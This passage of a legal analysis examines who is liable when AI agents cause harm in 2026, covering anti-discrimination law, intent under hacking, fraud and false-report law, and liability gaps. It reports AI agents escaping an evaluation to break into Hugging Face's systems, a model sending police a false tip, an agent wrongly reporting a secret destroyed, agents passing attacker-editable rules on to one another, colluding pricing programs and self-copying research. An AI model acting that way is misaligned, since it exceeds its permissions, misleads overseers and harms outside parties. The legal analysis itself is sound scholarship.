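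The EEOC has since withdrawn from much of this work. In September 2025 it told staff to close pending complaints that rested only on disparate impact. In July 2026 it voted 2–1 to propose ending a 60-year-old requirement that companies with at least 100 employees report the race and sex of their staff (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). The agency considers the reports unnecessary and burdensome. It has used them to choose its priorities and support some investigations (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*). The reports do not cover rejected applicants, but they could show whether a company's workforce changed after it started using an AI agent.

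In October 2026 the EEOC revoked its guidance on how employers may use arrest and conviction records, according to Law360's *EEOC Eliminates Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance*. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old guidelines that help employers avoid unintentional discrimination in hiring. The description fits the 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. Without them, employers would lose a convenient way to check for disparate impact, but courts could still find it from the statistics.

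Title VII still prohibits unjustified disparate impact, because an executive order cannot repeal a statute. A worker can sue after filing a complaint with the EEOC, even if the agency does nothing. The agency's retreat from enforcement hurts workers more when they have no evidence, because the EEOC can demand a company's records before anyone sues.

Private claims are also fairly secure in housing. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, so these claims would survive even if the housing department deleted its own disparate-impact rules, as it proposed in January 2026. In *Louis v. SafeRent*, tenants alleged that a company's screening scores disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. A federal judge let housing claims against the company proceed, and it settled for about $2.3 million in 2024.

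Claims over credit are less secure because the Supreme Court has never decided whether the federal law on lending discrimination covers disparate impact. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed a rule under which it would not. The change with the clearest effect came in December 2025, when the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. A 2001 Supreme Court decision had already prevented private individuals from enforcing those rules.

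State law covers part of what federal agencies have given up. Massachusetts obtained $2.5 million in 2025 from Earnest, a student lender, after alleging that its AI underwriting disadvantaged Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and required them to tell workers and applicants when they use it. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims since 1 October 2026. Like California's AB 316, that rule removes a defence, but the claimant must still prove the discrimination.

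### Employees and agents under the UK's Equality Act

Lin had to work out Workday's position from two words in a definition, but the UK's Equality Act 2010 covers employees and legal agents in more detail. Under section 109, an employer is liable for discrimination by an employee in the course of the job, much as it would be for a tort. A principal is liable for what a legal agent does with the principal's authority. Both are liable whether or not they knew or approved, but an employer has a defence if it took all reasonable steps to prevent the employee's act. Under section 110, the employee or agent is usually liable too.

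These sections apply only to acts of a "person", so an AI agent cannot be the employee or the legal agent, but this rarely helps the employer. If its AI agent marks women down for career gaps, the employer is applying that criterion itself, which is indirect discrimination under section 19 unless it is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. The employer probably could not rely on the "all reasonable steps" defence, because that defence concerns the acts of employees. An employer could therefore be liable for a biased AI agent where it might have had a defence for a biased recruiter.

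Suing the vendor may be harder in Britain than in California. In *Kemeh v Ministry of Defence* (2014), a contractor's employee racially insulted an army cook. The Court of Appeal held that doing work that benefited the ministry did not by itself make the employee its agent. A British court might therefore ask whether a company like Workday had authority to act on the employer's behalf, whereas Judge Lin asked which of the employer's functions the company had taken over. The Equality Act also covers anyone who knowingly helps another person to discriminate, but a vendor may not know how its system affects applicants.

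British law goes further than American law in two other ways. First, direct discrimination, the rough equivalent of disparate treatment, does not require a bad motive. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council let people swim for free once they reached state pension age, which was 60 for women and 65 for men. A 61-year-old man had to pay while his wife did not. The House of Lords held that this was direct sex discrimination, although the council only meant to help pensioners. An AI agent that used a criterion so closely tied to sex would create the same liability. Second, tribunals can compensate victims of unintentional indirect discrimination for injured feelings, though they must consider other remedies first.

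### Applicants who cannot bring a claim

Anti-discrimination law protects only certain groups. If an AI agent rejects everyone whose CV is in two columns, the applicants have no claim unless the rule also disadvantages a protected group. Title VII covers only employers with at least 15 employees, and the federal age discrimination law covers only those with at least 20.

The law also varies by sector. Suppose a shop's AI customer service agent learns to offer smaller refunds to customers with names common among Black Americans. The main federal law against racial discrimination in contracts, which dates from 1866, requires proof of intent, so these customers would have a much weaker federal claim than job applicants whom the same system rejected.

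Many victims never learn that they have a claim. More than 80% of US employers use AI in hiring, according to surveys cited in Reuters' report on the June ruling (carried by Claims Journal), but few people have sued. Experts told Reuters that many applicants may not know that AI was involved. New York City requires employers that use certain hiring tools to notify applicants and publish yearly bias audits, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation. The city has enforced the law poorly. In 2025, the state comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among 32 companies where the city had found one. Even applicants who are notified learn only that the employer uses such a tool, and they would still need to know how other people fared to tell whether they have a claim.

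An AI agent may also have changed by the time anyone tests it. Its developer may have replaced the model, the employer may have rewritten the instructions, or the agent may have set new criteria for each vacancy. Even an unchanged agent can score the same application differently each time. Any such variation makes it harder to show that one practice caused a disparity across thousands of decisions. Since October 2025, California has required employers to keep data from automated hiring decisions for four years. Those records could show whom the agent rejected, but an expert testing a fairer alternative would also need the model version that made the decisions, which the developer may have withdrawn.

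## What happens when the law requires intent?

A job applicant can win a disparate impact claim without proving that anyone meant to discriminate. But claims for fraud or hacking usually have an intent element, which means the victim must prove that the defendant acted with a particular state of mind, such as intention, knowledge or recklessness.

People generally intend a result if they want it or know that it is practically certain. They are reckless if they know about a serious risk and take it without good reason, and negligent if they should have known about the risk. The same act can be innocent or criminal depending on the person's state of mind, so someone who takes another diner's coat by mistake is not a thief.

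Requiring intent works well when the person with the state of mind also does the act or tells someone else to do it. An AI agent can separate the state of mind from the act. The man in Australia wanted a place in a fitness class, but he had apparently not thought about the reservation system when his agent allegedly broke into it.

### Fraud, price-fixing and intentional torts

An AI agent's false promise is hard to treat as civil fraud if no employee knew about it. A prosecutor would have the same trouble with wire fraud, which requires an intent to defraud.

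Price-fixing under Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement between competitors, and a shop that decides by itself to match a rival's prices has not made one. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano and colleagues let simple pricing programs compete in simulated markets. The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price, and to punish a rival's price cut with a temporary price war, although they could not communicate and were not told to collude. If real shops used such programs, customers could pay cartel prices that no two people had agreed on.

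AI agents can also write to each other, which gives a claimant a better argument. Under US law, two programs can already form a contract that no human reviewed, so a court could hold that they can form an illegal agreement too. A criminal case would be harder, because the prosecutor must also prove that the defendant intended to restrain trade or knew this was the likely effect.

Intentional torts such as battery and trespass do not require that the defendant want to hurt anyone. In *Garratt v. Dailey* (1955), a five-year-old boy moved a chair, and a woman who was about to sit on it fell and broke her hip. The Washington Supreme Court held that he was liable if he knew with substantial certainty that she would try to sit where the chair had been.

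A company that runs enough AI agents could be substantially certain that one of them will do damage. Chris Painter, the president of METR, testified that OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack, as Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports. Suppose each agent independently had one chance in 1,000 of breaking into an outside computer. The probability that at least one would do so is

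1 − 0.999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.995%

A developer that knows only that some of its many agents will eventually cause harm would probably not be found to have intended it. A construction company that builds enough bridges also knows that some of its workers will get hurt, and courts do not treat it as having intended those injuries. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* therefore limits the rule that knowledge can count as intent to defendants who know that they will harm a particular victim, or someone in a small group in one place. A developer that knew its agents kept attacking one company's servers would be closer to having intended the harm.

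### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), passed in 1986, is the main US hacking statute. It would be much more useful than negligence law to a company like Hugging Face, because the Act's definition of "loss" includes the reasonable cost of responding to an intrusion and restoring the system. A negligence claim for the same costs could fail under the economic loss rule.

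Subsection (g) lets victims sue over violations of the Act, usually if they lost at least $5,000 in a year. Because the suit must rest on a violation, a civil claimant has to prove the state of mind that the relevant criminal provision requires, but to a lower standard of proof than a prosecutor must meet.

These are the provisions most likely to apply to a break-in by an AI agent:

| Provision | What the defendant did | Required state of mind |
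|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Obtained information through unauthorised access | Intentional access |
| (a)(4) | Obtained something of value through unauthorised access | Knowing access, with intent to defraud |
| (a)(5)(A) | Sent code or commands that damaged a computer | Knowing transmission and intentional damage |
| (a)(5)(B) | Damaged a computer through unauthorised access | Intentional access and recklessness about the damage |
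| (a)(5)(C) | Caused damage and loss through unauthorised access | Intentional access only |

OpenAI's agents obtained private data, which looks like a violation of (a)(2), but that provision requires intentional access, and nobody at OpenAI intended to access Hugging Face's computers. The fraud provision fits less well because it also requires a dishonest plan. Provision (a)(5)(A) does not mention access, but it requires that someone wanted to cause damage or knew that damage was practically certain.

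Provision (a)(5)(C) comes close to strict liability because it makes intruders responsible even for damage that nobody could have expected. However, it applies only to intruders who meant to get in.

Subsection (g) also bars claims for the negligent design or manufacture of software. OpenAI could argue that this covers a complaint about how it trained and contained its agents. Hugging Face would answer that its complaint is about how OpenAI ran a test. That answer seems right, but Hugging Face would still have to prove intentional access.

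### Can a reckless test be a crime?

Some lawyers think the CFAA already covers this kind of incident. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, rely on the recklessness standard in (a)(5)(B). They think a prosecutor or a civil claimant could plausibly argue that a company disregards a known risk if it switches off a capable model's safeguards, tells it to exploit software flaws and leaves it a route to the internet.

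That is a convincing description of recklessness, especially given the warnings OpenAI received in May and early July. But the provision applies recklessness only to the damage, and the break-in itself must be intentional. A neighbour whose badly fenced dog gets into a house and knocks over a lamp would not be covered, because the neighbour did not intend the dog to get in.

Cohen and colleagues cite two cases, one of which is *United States v. Morris* (1991). Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that guessed passwords and exploited flaws to copy itself from one computer to the next. It copied itself far more often than he expected, and machines at universities and military sites crashed. Morris argued that the government had to prove he intended the damage. A federal appeals court held that the government had to prove only that he intended the unauthorised access, and upheld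 his conviction.

*Morris* shows that a program's author can be guilty even if nobody directs the program after its release. It would be a strong precedent against a person who sends an AI agent to break into one company's network and unintentionally crashes the whole system. It is much weaker against OpenAI, because Morris built his program to enter other people's computers, while OpenAI tried, however badly, to contain its agents.

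In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a car owner alleged that a remote software update from Porsche had damaged the car. A federal court in Georgia held that the owner had adequately alleged intent. Porsche meant to send the update to the car, even though it did not want to damage it. The case did not involve a program that entered a computer the program's owner had never meant it to reach.

A prosecutor could also argue that criminal law sometimes transfers intent from one victim to another, but OpenAI had no guilty intent to transfer. A man who shoots at one person and kills a bystander is guilty of murder because he meant to do something unlawful. OpenAI did intend its agents to break into the software in the test, but it was entitled to attack its own test targets.

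### Ohm's testimony and the prosecutors' view

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 that AI agents were exposing gaps in the law on cyberattacks. He suggested replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in any long account of the OpenAI incident. He said the result would read like "a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt" (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

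Ohm compares the agents to a human employee. An employee who did what the agents did would have had the necessary intent, and prosecutors could probably have charged the company as well. With no employee involved, nobody has that intent. Roll Call reports that Ohm still saw a place for criminal law but thought the need to prove intent, a standard written for humans, could limit it in some cases.

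Leonard Bailey, who used to run the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not consider a CFAA charge for these incidents under the present statute. The department's policy supports him, because it requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. OpenAI's staff did not link their agents to the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it.

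Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that this excuse works only once, because after several incidents AI companies know what their agents can do, and another break-in would be at least "knowing". The argument has some force, but knowing about a risk is not the same as knowing about an intrusion. A company that expects some of its agents to misbehave and runs them anyway is reckless, but that doesn't mean it knows one of them is inside a particular stranger's server.

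A court would also have to look at what a company knew when its agent acted, which may be very different from what the public knew by the time it heard about the incident. Anthropic's earliest intrusion happened in April, but the company found it only when it searched its records in July.

*Amazon v. Perplexity*, a dispute over a shopping agent that logged in to customers' Amazon accounts, is a stronger case. According to the International Center for Law & Economics' *WarGames, Shopping Bots, and the Statute Trap*, Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had violated the CFAA, because it continued after a cease-and-desist letter and evaded Amazon's technical barriers. An appeals court has suspended her order while it considers the case.

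Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) points out that Chesney's analysis did not depend on whether a human had directed each login. Perplexity had built an agent to enter Amazon's site and knew that Amazon objected, which was enough at this early stage. A company therefore doesn't need to know about every step its agent takes, but it probably needs to know that the agent is accessing a system whose owner objects.

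A user who gives a vague instruction to an agent they know can hack falls between Perplexity's case and OpenAI's. Alston & Bird think a court might ask whether the break-in was so foreseeable that deploying the agent amounted to knowing participation. A user who writes "get me that file, I don't care how" might well be guilty under that test. But foreseeability is a test for negligence, and a judge who relied on it alone would be ignoring the word "intentionally" in the statute.

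Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, tells the Attorney General to prioritise CFAA cases against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer", including through AI agents. Cohen and colleagues believe the order and the July incidents together create exposure that did not exist a few months earlier. The order may well make prosecutors keener to bring cases, but it does not solve the problem of intent, because a president cannot change what prosecutors have to prove.

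State law might be a little easier to use. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the nonprofit that sued OpenAI in September, relies on California's computer-access statute and wants an injunction instead of damages, Liu reports. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit". California's statute covers people who knowingly access someone else's computer or knowingly cause it to be accessed. The second category describes OpenAI's role better than the federal wording does, but the knowledge requirement applies there too.

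### England's Computer Misuse Act

English law has much the same gap. Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence by making a computer do something with intent to secure access that they know is unauthorised. The intent does not have to concern a particular computer, so a prosecutor would not need to show that anyone at OpenAI had Hugging Face in mind. But someone must still have intended to gain unauthorised access to some computer, and Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) concludes that no one appears to have had that intent.

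Section 3 covers people who recklessly impair a computer. As in the American provision, recklessness about the harm is enough, but the defendant must know that the act is unauthorised. Mishcon de Reya asks whether it should be an offence to recklessly or negligently release a system that can cause real-world cyber harm. A new offence would not automatically help victims get compensation, because the Act creates crimes and gives victims no right to sue.

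### A false tip to the police

According to Stanciuc, Anthropic had disclosed by 9 October 2026 that its models sent a fake tip to police during testing. Making a false report is an offence across the United States, but generally only if the person making it knows it is false. California's statute, for example, applies to a person who reports a crime "knowing the report to be false". If nobody at Anthropic knew that a model was about to contact the police, no human knew that the report was false.

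Imagining an employee in the model's place, as Ohm does for the hacking case, might not help a prosecutor prove intent. One of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had noted that its actions were "arguably unauthorized", which would be damaging evidence against a human. But an employee who called the police after mistaking a training exercise for a real crime would be innocent, and if a model made the same mistake, its logs would show no guilty knowledge either.

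Suppose such a tip named a real person and the police searched that person's home. The intent requirement would hinder compensation as well as punishment. In most states, people who report a crime have a qualified privilege against defamation claims. To overcome it, the victim usually has to show that the speaker knew the report was false or did not care whether it was true. Malicious prosecution requires malice, and the claim would fail anyway if the police never charged anyone. English law protects statements to the police even more strongly.

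Courts protect reports to the police so that people won't be afraid to make them. That is a good reason to forgive an honest witness who gets it wrong, but it hardly justifies protecting a company whose AI agent contacted the police without being asked.

### Where could the missing intent come from?

In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose judging AI systems by objective standards and holding the people and companies behind them responsible for meeting those standards. Intent rules exist partly to let people speak and act without fear of punishment for every mistake. AI systems have no such freedom to lose, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to extend the rules to them.

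When a law requires intent, a court could treat an AI system as intending the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. It could instead require reasonable care or impose strict liability. For the false tip, a court might ask whether a reasonable person with the same information would have believed the tip was true, and whether Anthropic had taken reasonable steps to stop its models from contacting outsiders during tests.

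Ayres and Balkin's proposal is the most straightforward way to help civil claimants, but it works badly in criminal law. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that a judge may not tell a jury that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their voluntary acts, because this would relieve the prosecution of its burden to prove intent. A judge also cannot replace "intentionally" in a statute with "carelessly". Applying the proposal to an offence like hacking therefore requires legislation. If the legislature chose a standard of reasonable care, the victims of careful companies would still get nothing.

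Daniel Gervais of Vanderbilt University and John Nay of Stanford's CodeX centre think courts can find intent without changing the law much. As Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026) describe the argument in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, courts have never been able to look inside a defendant's mind, so they infer intent from conduct. They also attribute intent to corporations, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay would have courts do the same for AI systems and hold a human or a company responsible.

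One proposal uses five factors to decide when to treat a system's conduct as intentional: how far it went beyond what a human directed, how persistently it pursued its goal despite obstacles, whether its design encouraged people to rely on it, how opaque it was, and where its deployer used it. OpenAI's agents would score highly on the first two because they went well beyond the test and kept working for days. The agents had not encouraged Hugging Face to rely on them, and their logs made them less opaque than many systems.

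The factors give a court a sensible way to describe an agent's behaviour, but they do not explain why that behaviour should count as the company's state of mind. When a court attributes intent to a corporation, it normally starts with an employee who had the intent, and with an AI agent there may be no such person. The first factor also has the odd effect that a court would find intent more readily the further an agent departs from its instructions, even though the people who gave those instructions had less reason to expect what happened.

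Autonomy and persistence are also weak evidence of what an agent knows. An agent could persistently pursue a false theory of a crime while believing it to be true. Gervais and Nay's approach seems more useful for civil claims such as trespass, where the court could ask whether the agent acted purposefully, than for offences that depend on knowing a particular fact.

A more conventional approach is to look at what the company's staff knew. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* gives the example of a small securities firm whose AI agent trades when its human traders are unavailable. Suppose the agent places large orders to move the price and then cancels them. Under federal law, this is spoofing if the trader intended to cancel the orders from the start. The firm's guilt would normally depend on the wrongful intent of specific employees, but its traders were unavailable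 when the agent placed the orders.

A court can sometimes add together what different employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by using several smaller cheques at once, and the bank did not file the required reports. A federal appeals court held that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew. This reasoning could help a case against OpenAI, where one team had seen the agents' message board and another team, which had not heard of it, rebuilt the service the agents used.

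Together, these facts show that OpenAI knew its agents could get out, but not that it knew they were inside Hugging Face, because no employee knew that. Courts have also been reluctant to find a company guilty by combining the states of mind of several innocent employees when an offence requires intent rather than knowledge.

A company can't protect itself by deliberately not finding out. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a company copied a competitor's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying. The Supreme Court treated this as knowledge. To meet that standard, a defendant must believe that a fact is probably true and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it, so recklessness is not enough. A deployer would meet it if it believed its agents were probably breaking into other systems and switched off their logs to avoid confirming this.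 OpenAI was monitoring its agents, though its alert came late.

Relying on what the staff knew is the fairest of these approaches for defendants and the least helpful for victims. It also gives companies a reason not to search their records the way Anthropic did, because a court could later use what they learn against them. The rule against deliberate ignorance covers only the more obvious ways of avoiding that knowledge.

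### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Hawley and Murphy would change the intent requirement instead of looking for someone who meets it. They announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026, the day after Ohm testified. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) so that developers and operators (roughly, deployers and users) could face criminal charges and civil claims.

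An operator would be liable for knowingly running an AI agent that recklessly causes damage or loss through hacking (Mills, 2026, *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*). A developer would be liable for failing to put reasonable safeguards in place if it knew, or had reason to know, what its system could do. Both the federal government and state attorneys general could bring cases (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*). Murphy has suggested that executives could go to prison.

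The bill replaces "intentionally accesses", the words that cause the problem. The operator would only have to know that it was running the agent, which is nearly always easy to prove. OpenAI knew that, and its warnings would be good evidence of recklessness. Anthropic would have a better defence because it believed its models had no internet access, which sounds more like carelessness than recklessness. The man who wanted a fitness class probably would not be liable unless he knew that his agent might break into computer systems.

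It is less obvious whose recklessness counts. If the operator must be reckless, a court can apply the ordinary test and ask what risks the operator knew about. If the agent must be reckless, the court has to decide what recklessness means for software, and would probably adopt an objective standard like Ayres and Balkin's.

Hawley described the plan as liability for reckless design, Roll Call reports, but the test for developers is closer to negligence. Every developer of a capable model has reason to know that it can hack, so most cases would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable, and the evidence would be much the same as in a negligence claim. Victims could recover more, however. If the bill keeps the CFAA's definition of loss, a developer would have to pay for investigating and repairing an intrusion. Congress would also need to ensure that the existing bar on claims for negligent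 software design did not block these claims.

Courts occasionally send people to prison for negligence. In *United States v. Hanousek* (1999), a worker on an Alaskan railway project hit an oil pipeline with a backhoe and polluted a river. A federal appeals court upheld his supervisor's conviction for negligently discharging oil, even though the supervisor was off duty at home at the time. The threat of prison might make AI executives more careful, but it could also discourage them from running the tests that reveal what their models can do.

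Bailey raised a different doubt, about whether amending the CFAA for AI agents would help. He told Johnson that laws like it are supposed to be "technology neutral". A special rule for AI agents could produce strange results, because the old requirement of intentional access would still apply if a program without AI escaped from a careless company's test and damaged the same servers.

Ohm would go further than the senators for the worst accidents. In *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, LaCasse reports that he proposed letting people sue developers and deployers under the CFAA for cyberattacks by their agents, as well as strict liability for serious physical injury or death. Liu reports that he would extend strict liability to damage to critical infrastructure. If a hospital patient died after an AI agent shut down the computers, the family could then sue without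 having to prove anyone's state of mind.

The senators' bill covers only hacking. A person whom an AI agent falsely reported to the police would still have to identify someone who knew the report was false. Customers who overpaid because two shops' agents had learned not to compete would still have to prove an agreement.

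## When is there nobody for the victim to recover from?

Philosophers discussed a version of this problem long before AI agents existed. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because that person knows how it will behave and can control it. A machine that keeps learning can come to follow rules that nobody wrote, so Matthias thought it would be unfair to blame anyone for what it then does. One of his examples is an elevator that learns when people use it and one day leaves some executives waiting so long that they miss an important meeting.

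Sceptics reply that somebody always chose to build the machine, release it and let it run unsupervised. The philosopher Deborah Johnson argued in 2015 that a gap in responsibility would arise only if people accepted one, since they decide how to design such machines and who must answer for them. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI agents, arguing that someone selected the model, gave it credentials and decided whether to record its actions. The sceptics are right about most of the incidents of 2026, in which people made identifiable mistakes. Their argument is weaker if a careful developer releases a system that later does something nobody could have expected. The developer is responsible for taking the risk, but less clearly deserves blame for the result.

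Legal liability is a separate question from blame. Courts can make a careful employer pay for an employee's mistake. They can also deny a victim compensation when somebody was plainly at fault, for example because the loss was purely financial, so a victim may get no money even if the sceptics are right about blame.

Stanciuc reports that Gabriel Weil warned in October 2026 that AI agents could do what would be crimes for a human without anyone being liable. He is largely right about hacking, because hacking law requires intent. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) proposes three changes to hold companies responsible for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) also finds that essential gaps remain, especially for model developers.

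Where the law is unsettled, the victim may still have someone to recover from, because a court could rule in the victim's favour. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security told Bloomberg that nobody yet knows whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share the responsibility (quoted in Eastland). On 16 November 2026 the State of California sued OpenAI over several alleged cyberattacks, including the one on Hugging Face. The state alleges that OpenAI tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026). The case may soon test part of the question Hayum describes, but a win for California would not by itself compensate Hugging Face.

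### Everyone took reasonable care

If a caretaker forgets to close a valve and floods the shop downstairs, the caretaker's employer has to pay. If a well-tested AI agent makes the same mistake, the shop may be unable to prove that a company was careless or that a product was defective.

Many accidents that nobody could reasonably have prevented go uncompensated. If a driver has a sudden heart attack and hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian usually has no negligence claim. AI agents create a new gap in compensation only where they replace people whose carelessness would have made an employer liable. A court could close that gap by extending respondeat superior to software, or a legislature could impose strict liability, which Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares to the rule for owners of pet tigers.

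The argument for this gap comes from legal doctrine. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic are poor examples of the gap because both companies failed to take fairly obvious precautions.

### The deployer is unknown

This gap has already appeared in practice. In February 2026, an AI agent attacked a software maintainer in a blog post. The person behind the agent later explained anonymously how they had set it up. The maintainer then knew what the agent had done and roughly why, but not whom to sue.

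American courts let a victim sue a "John Doe" and then demand the account holder's details from the website or internet provider. Because the Constitution protects anonymous speech, judges usually want evidence of a real claim first. English courts can order similar disclosure from a business that became involved in someone else's wrongdoing. Neither procedure helps if the account holder gave a false name and hid their internet address.

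Freely downloadable models make it harder to identify who ran an AI agent. When an agent runs on a developer's servers, the developer has the user's account and payment records, and often a log of what the agent did. OpenAI could connect its agents to the Hugging Face attack because it had such records. If a person runs a downloaded model on their own computer, the developer has none of these records. The victim could still try a negligence claim against the developer for releasing the model.

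An AI agent might eventually outlast its deployer, though this remains hypothetical. According to research that Anthropic published in October 2026, cited by Blycha and colleagues, AI models may be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre. If copies kept running on hijacked computers after the original user had died or disappeared, the victim would have nobody to pursue except the developer.

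### Several AI agents were involved

In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave AI agents email accounts, a shared chat server and control of their own virtual computers. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave. In one case, a researcher asked an agent they did not own to protect a secret in an email. The agent had no tool for deleting a single message, so it disabled its whole email setup and reported that the secret was gone, although the data could still be recovered.

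Shapira and colleagues ask whether the fault lay with the researcher who made the request, the agent, the owner who set no access controls, the programmers whose framework gave the agent unrestricted access, or the company that trained the model. They conclude that responsibility is "neither clearly attributable nor enforceable under current designs". That is too strong as a claim about the law. A victim can sue several parties and a court can hold more than one liable, so there is no liability gap just because many parties may be at fault. Here the person who made the request would be an obvious defendant, and the experimenters had a record of the conversation.

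Another case in the study better shows how tracing could fail. A researcher persuaded an agent to store a link to a set of rules that the researcher could edit at any time. The agent then shared the link with a second agent without being asked. If the second agent had gone on to harm a stranger, its owner might never have heard of the person who wrote the rules, and the stranger would have needed both agents' records to identify that person. No such harm occurred in the study, so the case is more evidence of a risk than of an existing gap in the law.

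The closest real example is the US stock market crash of 6 May 2010, which involved much simpler programs than AI agents. Automated traders reacted to one another's orders, and share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. Regulators took almost five months to publish an explanation, and in 2015 prosecutors charged a London trader with contributing to the crash. An ordinary investor who had sold at the bottom could not have carried out such an investigation. The exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades, which gave some investors a remedy without anyone having to prove fault.

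Srinivasan (2026), in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, argues that California's AB 316 is written for a simple chain of developer, deployer and user, and that harm from several interacting agents will not fit that chain. Before courts have to improvise, she wants lawmakers to require records that let investigators trace such harm. Her concern about evidence is sound, but AB 316 only stops defendants from blaming the AI's autonomy, so it does not prevent a victim from suing the companies behind several agents at once.

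Blycha and colleagues argue more broadly that there is a "legal attribution gap" because nobody can reliably answer certain questions about each act at the speed an AI agent works. These include whom the agent was acting for, whether it had authority, and who is liable for any loss. Existing technical standards can establish that an agent had permission to connect to a system, but not which contract limited what it could agree to there.

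One example involves two AI agents, one making payments for a bank and the other managing a corporate customer's money. Each has working credentials for the other's system, but the limits on their authority are in documents that neither can read while making a payment. If a payment goes wrong, the companies may have no record of whether anyone authorised it.

That is a real weakness, but mostly one of evidence. Both companies are known, and the contract between them and the law of authority can still determine who bears the loss. Courts rarely decide legal questions as fast as events happen, whether humans or machines are involved. In *Quoine v B2C2*, a Singapore court had no trouble identifying the parties to a contract that two programs had made during the night. The paper is also partly a case for its authors' own product design, a registry linked to machine-readable contracts. It lists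 among the unresolved matters how to test that design and how to deal with participants who stay outside it. Those participants are likely to include the ones victims find hardest to identify.

### The defendant cannot pay or is out of reach

A victim can win in court and still get nothing if the defendant can't pay. Asbestos victims faced this problem when manufacturers went bankrupt, and it could easily recur if small companies deploy AI agents that can do far more damage than the companies could pay for. No case involving an AI agent seems to have raised this problem yet.

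The lack of money also affects how careful a company is. If p is the probability of an accident, L is the loss and A is everything the company owns, the most it can expect to pay is

p × the smaller of L and A

Suppose a start-up with $2 million runs an AI agent that has a 1% chance of causing a $50 million loss. The expected harm is $500,000, but the start-up's expected payment is only $20,000. It therefore has no financial reason to buy a $100,000 safeguard that would remove the risk. According to a LawAI commentary, existing tort law does not adequately deter very large harms.

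Victims may also struggle to recover from a foreign company. An American court may lack power over a company that has little connection with the state, and a claimant who wins may still have to persuade a foreign court to enforce the judgment. The EU's new product liability rules partly address this by letting victims sue the importer or the manufacturer's representative in the EU, but there may be no importer if someone downloads a foreign model.

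Liability insurance would normally help a company pay, but some insurers have begun to exclude AI. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for much of the American market, has offered insurers three optional exclusions for generative AI. Form CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation. CG 40 48 excludes only defamation and similar harms, and CG 35 08 applies to separate product liability policies. The forms define generative AI as a system that is trained on data and can create content such as text or code, a definition that covers almost every current AI agent.

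These forms may matter less than they appear to, because general liability policies usually don't cover purely financial loss or lost data anyway. A broader exclusion from the insurer W. R. Berkley could have more effect. It applies to policies for company directors and professional mistakes, and removes coverage for claims arising from practically any use of AI. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG and Great American had also asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks, though an insurer with permission to use an exclusion may not have put it in its policies.

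Douglas, in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, attributes part of insurers' difficulty with AI to foreseeability and causation, since models can fail unpredictably. But some insurers see a market, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling cover through Lloyd's of London for losses from AI tools that perform badly. A company that deploys an AI agent may therefore be able to buy insurance, but it can no longer assume its ordinary policy is enough.

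### The contract leaves the loss with the customer

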